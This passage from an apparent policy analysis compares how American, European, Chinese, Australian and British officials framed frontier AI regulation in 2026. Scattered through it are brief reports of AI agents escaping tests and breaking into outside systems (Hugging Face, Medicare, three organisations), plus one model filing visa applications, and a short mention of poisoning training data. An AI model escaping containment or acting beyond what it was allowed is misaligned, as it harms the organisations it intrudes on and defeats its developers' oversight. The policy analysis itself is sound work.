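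Ministers gave mixed accounts of how much investment mattered. When the plan came out, an interviewer asked Ayres whether the government had avoided firm guardrails so as not to scare investors, and he said no (*Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*). Seven months later, Prime Minister Albanese cited the danger of losing investment as a reason not to legislate for every risk. He was speaking about a different policy, but his remark makes it harder to believe that investment played no part in the earlier one. Ministers may also want data centres without any company persuading them.

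A shortage of parliamentary time seems the least convincing explanation for Britain. Every government has more bills than it can pass, and a law on frontier AI would take up scarce drafting staff. Yet the 2026 King's Speech included several other digital bills, one of which would loosen rules for AI tests. When ministers wanted powers over AI companies in October, they proposed adding them to a bill already before Parliament. Limited time may have affected the form of the legislation, but ministers chose which bills to leave out based on their priorities.

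The causes of the later move towards regulation are clearer, at least in Australia. Albanese presented his regulator as a response to the Medicare breach and announced it on the day he published the review of that breach. Britain's October measures followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests, and the Commons committee cited such incidents as a reason to act. Eight months before the Medicare breach, Ken McCallum of MI5 had warned about AI systems that evade human control, and the Australian government had anticipated "new and unknown threats" in its own plan. Those warnings helped to justify more testing and planning, but both governments moved towards binding powers only after AI agents had broken into real systems.

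## Which framing prevailed in the United States

Fear of Washington's reaction helped stop Australia and Britain from regulating frontier developers, and in 2025 that fear was justified. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results for their largest models. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI, and in July the White House published an AI Action Plan that mostly aimed to remove rules and speed up data centre construction. But under the plan, CAISI was also to test frontier models for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Voluntary testing on security grounds was therefore American policy before Mythos appeared, and in 2026 officials argued over whether to go further.

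The strictest suggestion came from an economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council. On 6 May he said that developers might have to prove future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The FDA can keep a drug off the market until the maker satisfies the agency, so a similar rule for AI would let officials block a model indefinitely. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. But Congress had given CAISI at most $10 million to expand, while the FDA spends billions a year.

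### Bessent and the cyber director

After calling in the bank chiefs in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept pressing for action on Mythos. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported on 22 May that he was unhappy with how slowly Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was moving to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. Cairncross's White House office coordinates the government's cyber security work. The two men also disagreed about which of them was responsible for what.

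Part of the problem may be the office itself, which Congress created in 2021 and which has about 85 staff. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, explains that the director has many duties but few powers of his own, so his influence depends on the president's confidence in him. Cairncross had told senators that he had no technical background in cyber security, though a range of professionals in the field endorsed him, including the first director. Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, as it once gave the US trade representative that responsibility for trade policy.

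The charge of delay comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have been on Bessent's side. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports Cairncross's complaint that the Treasury had become too involved. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together. Frazier finds Cairncross's reported hesitancy hard to explain, because Cairncross had promised senators that he would improve information sharing between government and companies, which was much of what Bessent wanted.

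Bessent is responsible for financial stability, and he behaved as financial authorities usually do, although one would expect a finance minister to worry about slowing an industry. This is a good reason not to assume that a treasury has a single view of AI. One would expect a cyber official such as Cairncross to worry about attacks, and he had no industry of his own to protect.

### The order of 2 June 2026

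The White House had invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cyber security on 21 May. Hours beforehand, he postponed the signing without warning Bessent or Cairncross. According to Frazier, he was urged to do so by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the administration's AI czar in March and who claimed to speak for the industry. Sacks argued that the laboratories were already letting the government test their models, and that the order might slow American companies when they were only narrowly ahead of China. The first argument is weak, because an order asking companies to do what they already do would be unlikely to slow them down.

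He signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It sets up two main schemes, one of which is a clearinghouse for software flaws. If several companies use AI to search the same programs, they may waste effort on the same flaw or overwhelm the people who have to repair it. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the searches, check that the flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the repairs. This is close to what the Bank of England later said the financial system needed.

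The other is a voluntary review of new models. Officials devise classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose which partners get early access to strengthen their defences.

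| Task | Lead | Consulted | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | Nobody outside government |
| Classified hacking tests and voluntary review | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | White House chief of staff, science adviser, Commerce | Nobody outside government |
| Deciding which models count | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA | Nobody outside government |
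| Defence of civilian federal computers | CISA | Budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | Federal agencies |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues directives that other federal agencies must follow. But the order explicitly avoids compelling developers, stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

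The review is also narrow. It covers only models with "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or one that tended to evade its operators, would not qualify without them. British intelligence chiefs were already discussing both of those dangers, but the American order addressed only the cyber risk that had frightened the banks.

Officials and senators disagreed about how much Trump had weakened the draft. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared the final text with a leaked version and found one notable change, which cut the government's time with a new model from 90 days to 30. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent at a hearing on 3 June that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary". Bessent replied that the only difference was a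 tighter deadline for setting up the clearinghouse, also cut from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). CSIS says the leaked draft was voluntary too, so Warner may have seen a different one. But Bessent did not mention the shorter review, which was the change that mattered to developers.

### Who was put in charge

Many cyber specialists were surprised that the Treasury was chosen to run the clearinghouse. When a Republican congressman asked why CISA was not in charge, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, answered that criminals mostly use AI for financial gain. That is a fair reason to involve the Treasury in countering fraud and extortion, but a weaker reason to put it in charge of flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, which a hostile state might attack without wanting money.

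*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response. The center suspects that the administration was filling a gap it had created. Trump's officials had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out almost all its senior career officials, and the White House wanted to cut another $700 million from its budget. CISA had been without a Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office.

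CSIS makes a similar complaint, that the departments with most of the government's technical knowledge ended up in consulting roles. This is true of the clearinghouse but less so of the tests, which the NSA and CISA run jointly with the Treasury, and for which the NSA's director makes the most important technical decision. Cairncross and the National Security Council fared worst. Cairncross leads none of the four tasks in the table, and the order gives no role to the council, which normally coordinates such work for the president, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

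CSIS concluded more broadly that "accelerationists", people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, "still rule the roost". Its best evidence is that the order changed very little. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test models before release, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. CSIS also thought this was a mistake economically, because AI companies' high value depends on widespread use, and a distrustful public may not use their products.

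The Arms Control Association instead saw in the same events a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which companies had been left fairly free to act as they chose. It counted as part of the change a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which Trump signed on 5 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as demanding faster adoption and requiring that the systems in use be robust and controllable. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must help guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. The memorandum is cautious about theft and about the government's own systems, but its first aim is speed, so it fits CSIS's description at least as well as the Association's.

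### The export controls on Anthropic

CSIS's conclusion soon needed qualifying. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out its use as a basis for licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models down, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology, which comes mainly from a 2018 statute. American rules can treat giving such technology to a foreigner as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States, which would explain why the ban applied by nationality instead of location. Commerce could do this without violating the June order. The order's clause against licensing, which had reassured some developers, applied only to the section on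 frontier models, and another clause preserved every department's existing powers.

The reason for the ban was less clear than its legal basis. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries might exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Axios reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent. If this was the same warning, its source had mixed interests, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells models that compete with Claude. The government had not yet set up the classified tests that might have shown how serious the loophole was. Some people wondered whether the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had played a part, but the administration's allies denied that it had.

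Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gained a good deal of influence by signing the letter. Axios says he had in effect created a licensing regime that could later extend to other labs. Within days he was at the G7 summit discussing how to widen access to advanced models, while Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, held technical meetings in Washington. The ban had ended, or at least loosened, by late July, when Britain's AISI was testing agents based on Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic's top models were among those that had gone through the voluntary reviews, which Commerce was managing even though the June order had given it only a consulting role.

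The government's toughest restriction on a frontier model in 2026 therefore came from the Commerce Department, which exists to promote business. The ban shows that economic officials were willing to use legal force when they thought a foreign adversary might benefit. It doesn't show that they had stopped thinking about growth, because Commerce used a security law and gave a security reason. The available law also shaped the remedy. Shutting out foreigners makes sense against spies, but it would not stop an American criminal or make a model that escaped from its operators any less dangerous.

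### Bessent on China and liability

Bessent had pushed harder than anyone else in the cabinet for oversight, but he told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June that the "biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that he ranked this above both safety and job losses. He also argued that China was willing to talk about AI only because America was ahead. On this view, oversight is worth having as long as it does not make America lose its lead, and 30 days of voluntary testing probably would not.

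By September the argument had turned to the companies themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down together, and safety researchers had publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. Bessent told CNBC on 21 September that the government would not become a "liability shield" for laboratories that talked of a 10 per cent chance of extinction. "They can slow down any time they want to," he said. He blamed OpenAI's managers for an incident in which its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (Pringle, 2026) pairs Bessent's remarks with a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

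Bessent's position has a respectable economic basis. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows more about its own product than any official does. Liability works well for something like the Hugging Face break-in, which had an identifiable victim and a wealthy culprit, but badly for a catastrophe. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so damage beyond that point costs it nothing extra, and no one would be left to sue after human extinction.

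His other claim, that laboratories can slow down whenever they like, is true of each one acting alone, but competition law makes a joint slowdown risky. The antitrust waiver Amodei had publicly requested is also much less than immunity from damages claims, though companies may have asked for more in private.

Bessent was more willing to act on safety abroad. On 20 September he led talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, ahead of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a regular dialogue and a system for notifying each other about AI safety problems, with an emphasis on national security. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's computers without anyone ordering it to, a prompt warning might stop the victim from treating the break-in as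 an attack. The system would do much less to prevent the break-in, and it depends on a government learning promptly what its own companies' models have done, but OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

Some people had expected Bessent to become the administration's new AI czar. On 25 September Trump ruled him out, saying that Bessent did not want the job and was doing well at the Treasury.

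### The voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main AI companies, and six of the companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The controls include protections against models getting into systems they were not meant to enter, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord therefore at least touches on loss of control, unlike the June order.

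Auditors, internal controls and reports to the board are the tools of financial regulation. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 because of accounting fraud, Congress made senior executives vouch personally for their companies' accounts and controls. Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director and a former Silicon Valley investor, thinks the accord can gain some legal force from such rules. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that he and other officials argue that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor warns a company that its model is unsafe and the company tells investors otherwise, the investors may be able to sue.

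This argument has some merit, particularly for publicly traded companies. But securities law protects investors, and a company could tell its shareholders the whole truth about a dangerous model and still release it. The Enron comparison also raises a problem for a voluntary scheme. Enron paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, tens of millions of dollars a year, and Andersen approved its accounts. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. The AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the accord is not binding.

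### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, but reports differ about the rest of the leadership. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Kupor. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Clayton and Ferguson lead it together, and Curi calls Kupor a co-chair. Stan (2026) probably gives the clearest account in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, which says all four lead the force, with Clayton as chair and Michael as a vice chair. None of these accounts lists Bessent, though the force reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had worked with Bessent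 toward some oversight.

Formally, the president had moved AI policy from economic officials to an intelligence chief, but the people matter as much as their posts. Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). His first statement of aims resembled that of a productivity body. He told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation (AFP, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). Ferguson had already publicly expressed suspicion of the companies' requests.

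The disagreements did not divide economic agencies from security agencies either. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles favour some oversight, while Michael and Sacks fear that new rules or a slowdown would harm competition. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was thus more willing to restrain AI companies than Michael, a senior defence official. This difference makes sense because defence ministries tend to fear slow adoption most. Kupor opposed detailed legislation because it might be out of date at once. He also told Curi that there was "no daylight" within the administration on the main point, that "we need to win".

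The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to report, until about 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". This framing is much wider than the June order's, and the third area probably covers loss of control. The council's members include Sacks, whose objections had delayed the June order.

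Clayton and his colleagues also sent the laboratories a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. But participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, Stan reports, citing Bloomberg. They divided up the work instead. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord, which gives the cyber director a larger role than he had in June. Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards.

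Michael may find it hard to get full reports from companies. He led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, and companies tend to be less frank with an official who might use their admissions against them. The United States dealt with this problem in aviation in the 1970s by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect their confidential reports of near misses for the regulator, which can. There is no public sign of a similar separation for AI.

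The task force's most concrete product so far is a set of deadlines for the accord's four main goals, which its leaders agreed with the six signatories at a meeting on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that outside auditors are due to be hired by the end of December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The deadlines make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has hired an auditor as promised, but not whether the auditor can see anything important or what happens after a bad report.

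### Binding rules and voluntary promises

By December security officials were leading American AI policy but had not imposed binding safeguards on the companies that build frontier models. The compulsory measures they obtained apply mostly to the government itself. CISA can give orders to civilian agencies. In June Trump also signed a memorandum on the computers that handle classified information, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) says it will hold their owners and operators to cyber security requirements. These measures are useful defences against a model that someone else has built. Commerce imposed the only compulsory limit on access to a model, four months before the Super Intelligence Force existed.

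A lack of legal power explains some of this. The Brennan Center argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test models and perhaps license them, which it has not done. But the executive branch had more power than it chose to use. Biden had obtained test results by invoking the Defense Production Act, and Lutnick cut off two models with a letter. Trump could have used the Act the same way and published conditions for cutting off models.

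His own preferences seem a better explanation. He cancelled the May signing because he feared that the order would stifle innovation, and in September he was still saying that AI needed no guardrail except himself. The officials around him, including Bessent, Clayton, Kupor and those at the Pentagon, all wanted most to stay ahead, which made compulsion hard to argue for. They disagreed mainly about how much testing was compatible with that aim. In 2026 the government examined the risks that its security agencies feared, from software flaws in April to rogue agents in October, but how far it would go depended on its fear of losing the race, a fear that treasuries and defence ministries share.

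CSIS's judgement from June has therefore held up fairly well on regulation. It fits less well with the administration's readiness to coerce a single company, which is closer to the Brennan Center's picture of a "seesaw". That readiness may make the voluntary arrangements stronger than they look. A developer can legally release a model after 30 days even if the NSA objects, but the Brennan Center points out that it would risk retaliation, and every laboratory saw what happened to Anthropic. But a company can't tell in advance which conduct will bring a ban. It therefore has more reason to stay on good terms with the White House, and less idea of what to test and fix, than it would under a published rule.

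The force could still recommend something firmer in February. Kupor has suggested that it may divide AI regulation among existing agencies. The Treasury, Commerce and the Pentagon would then each probably keep treating the risks they already know as the most urgent.

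## Which framing prevailed in the European Union and China

Australia, Britain and the United States belong to the same intelligence alliance and watch one another's policies closely, so the patterns they share may not hold for other governments. The European Union and China are useful tests because their institutions are very different. The EU has strong market regulators but no army or spy service of its own. In China, the Communist Party directs both the economic ministries and the security agencies.

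### A market law that leaves out national security

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly regulates the sale of products. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules so that goods and services can move freely between member states. European law already required makers of lifts, toys and medical devices to show that a product meets common requirements before selling it, sometimes with a check by an outside body. The Act applies the same method to "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or a safety component in a machine. It also protects fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and bans a few uses.

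The Act does not cover systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, negotiators settled this exclusion in the final stages of talks. *Recital 24* of the preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, cites the treaty article that leaves national security to the member states. The Act applies if the police use a face-recognition program to find a robber, but not if an intelligence service uses the same program only to find spies. Verfassungsblog warns that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, and a police unit that hunts terrorists could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

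Security agencies also had no formal part in writing the Act. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose EU laws, and its digital department drafted this one. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then had to approve it. Intelligence services can lobby their own ministers, but outsiders seldom learn what they say.

The EU's AI Act also covers several of the dangers that intelligence agencies describe. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have to assess and reduce what the Act calls "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to society. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists among these risks loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. These duties were nearly dropped after France, Germany and Italy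 argued in November 2023 for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models, partly to protect European developers.

### From Draghi's report to the Digital Omnibus

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, strengthened the economic case against the AI Act. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had asked him to report on why Europe was falling behind. In his 2024 report, he found that about 70 per cent of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States, and counted around 100 European laws on technology. He criticised the Act for placing extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He also complained of unclear overlaps between the Act and the GDPR (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

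A year later, Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, asked more specifically for the EU to pause the next stage of the Act, on high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks". Euronews (2025) reports that more than 40 heads of European companies had already called for delays that year. Draghi had few complaints about the rules already in force, and said the code of practice for general-purpose models had clarified developers' responsibilities. But he thought regulators should generally judge models after the fact, by their real-world abilities and the risks they had demonstrated. This resembles the Australian Productivity Commission's preference for legislating later, and has the same weakness when the first demonstration of a risk could be a catastrophe.

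The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in a package of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It presented the delay as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce the regulatory burden. It estimated that the amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million in compliance costs, less than €1 per EU resident. Savings that small could hardly close the gap with American developers, so the economic case depends more on whether uncertainty was discouraging investment.

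The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were "technical in nature" and offered no real policy options to compare. That description fits the merging of two application forms, but not a delay in protecting people from discriminatory hiring software, since one obvious alternative was to keep the original date. As in its 2021 assessment of the Act, the Commission quantified the costs of compliance but not the harm that might occur during the delay.

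| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have applied. For some products the delay will last longer than the table shows, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch before that date and avoid significant design changes afterward.

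The official explanation for the delay is partly practical. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes it to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up authorities, which together threatened to raise companies' costs. Companies can hardly prove that they meet unfinished standards, so some delay might have been necessary even without Draghi.

But the competitiveness argument clearly helped. The Council of the EU's 29 June 2026 press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the simplification programme to October 2024, when national leaders asked the EU's institutions to respond to Draghi's report and to another on the single market. The leaders called for a "simplification revolution" the next month, and the Commission began proposing packages of amendments in February 2025. This is better evidence of economic influence than any published about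 the Australian Treasury and the guardrails.

Parliament or a large enough group of member states could have blocked the Omnibus. Talks stalled in late April 2026 over which products the Act should cover through existing safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Negotiators eventually agreed that the Act would not apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Anyone who wanted a delay had a strong reason to compromise, because the old duties would have taken effect in August without a deal.

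The result included more than deregulation. After a scandal over the chatbot Grok, legislators added a ban on AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent. They also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on advanced models, sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

### The Commission's powers over frontier developers

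Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers and access to a model for testing, require them to reduce a risk, and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Neither Britain's AISI nor America's CAISI has powers like these. But the Commission's powers mainly cover what a company sells in Europe, and none clearly allows it to stop a training run in California.

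The AI Office would rather not use the Commission's enforcement powers often. It prefers to start with confidential "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Officials can learn a good deal this way, but the public cannot tell whether a company has fixed a problem or persuaded officials not to pursue it.

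The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety around the time of the alarm over Mythos. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission began making the security argument because of cyber attacks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, warned in July that advanced AI could produce ways to exploit software flaws in minutes or hours (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Her portfolio covers both the digital economy and security. In London or Washington, different ministers would probably have made the economic and security arguments.

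In August, after the summer's incidents, the Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 9 October, the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

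OpenAI came under closer scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic because its Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked developers, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

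Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, and all these break-ins happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world. But the Act's definition of such testing seems to describe planned trials rather than escapes.

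The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "development" as well as from sale or use. If a company already sells such a model in Europe, the Commission could argue that poor containment during later tests breaches this duty. Stanciuc reports a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 also refers to risks "at Union level", which may be why officials asked whether the agents had harmed organisations based in the EU.

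If the companies win this argument, the EU will have strong powers over models on sale but weak ones over the more capable models that developers test internally. The Commission knew in 2025 that the research exemption was unclear and promised guidance, particularly with developers of medicines and medical devices in mind. Rules in force since August govern access to models, the use of outside experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Much of the evidence may therefore stay secret even if the Commission imposes a fine.

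So far the economic frame has prevailed in Europe for hiring software and machinery, while the Commission has taken a harder line on frontier models. Australia reached a similar division in November 2026, after an AI agent broke into its Medicare portal. Europe, however, had written its frontier rules before any such break-in and had put a market regulator in charge of them. An economic agency can evidently take loss of control seriously when the law makes it responsible for the problem. Draghi's approach does not necessarily conflict with the investigations, since he wanted regulators to act on demonstrated risks such as the break-ins.

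### China's growth agenda

The main Chinese document on the economic side is the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2025). The State Council, China's cabinet, made its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, responsible for coordinating the work. The document aims for adoption of new AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It does not explain how officials should measure adoption, so local governments may find it easy to report success.

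AI Plus is more interventionist than the growth agendas of English-speaking treasuries. The Productivity Commission mostly wants the government not to interfere with companies, whereas Chinese planners tell ministries and provinces where to promote AI, from factories to hospitals. The industry ministry and seven other bodies followed in January 2026 with a manufacturing plan that calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027.

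The State Council's document does mention risks. It tells officials to assess AI's effect on employment and steer innovation towards work that creates jobs, a concern close to that of India's finance ministry. It also names opaque models, false outputs and discrimination, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. But it sets numerical targets only for adoption. Provincial officials can expect questions from Beijing if they miss a target, but they can much more easily neglect a vague duty to guard against risk.

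### Warnings from the security side

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warns the public about AI through its account on the messaging service WeChat. In August 2025 it described how attackers could "poison" a model by slipping false material into its training data. It cited research in which harmful output rose by 11.2 per cent when false text made up only 0.01 per cent of the data. It has also warned that careless use of AI tools could expose sensitive files to people abroad. The notices are mostly about spies, leaks and tampering. Because they are meant to teach office workers good habits, they reveal little about what the ministry tells China's leaders.

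The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has discussed loss of control more openly. In 2024 a standards committee working under its guidance published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which raised the possibility that AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. The second edition, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. This language was at least as direct as anything MI5 had said publicly by then. But companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

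The regulator's binding rules deal mainly with content. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register. Officials can therefore keep a model from the Chinese public, a power that Britain and the United States lack. But they designed this power largely to prevent political trouble, so a chatbot that acceptably answers questions about topics such as Tiananmen Square could still help someone make a pathogen.

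The 2023 rules also show economic concerns limiting a regulator. The first draft, in April, would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version, in July, required companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted models not offered to the public in China. The planning agency and the industry and science ministries signed the final version alongside the regulator. Their signatures suggest they helped soften it, though complaints from companies and legal scholars may have mattered as much.

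China has also held off on a general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan referred only to legislative work on the healthy development of AI. Lawmakers instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, provides for both support for research and stronger monitoring of risks. A government can thus prefer narrow rules to a general law without pressure from Washington, which was the best-documented reason for Australia's preference.

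### Where the Chinese division breaks down

China's industry ministry has a security role as well as an economic one. Since 2021, companies have had to tell it about flaws in their software and network products within two days of discovering them. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry's system passes these reports to bodies that include part of the Ministry of State Security. The rule helps companies repair their products, but it may also help Chinese spies break into products that other people use. The reports become more valuable for both purposes as AI finds more flaws.

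The Cyberspace Administration is both a government regulator and the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Xi also heads the Party's national security commission. When ministries disagree, the Party's leaders can settle the matter without publishing a reason, so outsiders usually see only the agreed text. They cannot tell whether the Ministry of State Security objected to the AI Plus targets or whether the planning agency delayed the AI law. Chinese officials seldom air their disputes and censors limit what the press can report, so the lack of a public quarrel like the one between Scott Bessent and America's cyber director does not show that the ministries agree.

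Translation also hides some of the differences. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so the translator's choice can make a Chinese rule sound like a product standard or a counter-espionage measure. The duties a rule imposes and the agency that enforces them are a better guide to its purpose than its use of *anquan*.

### The draft export controls

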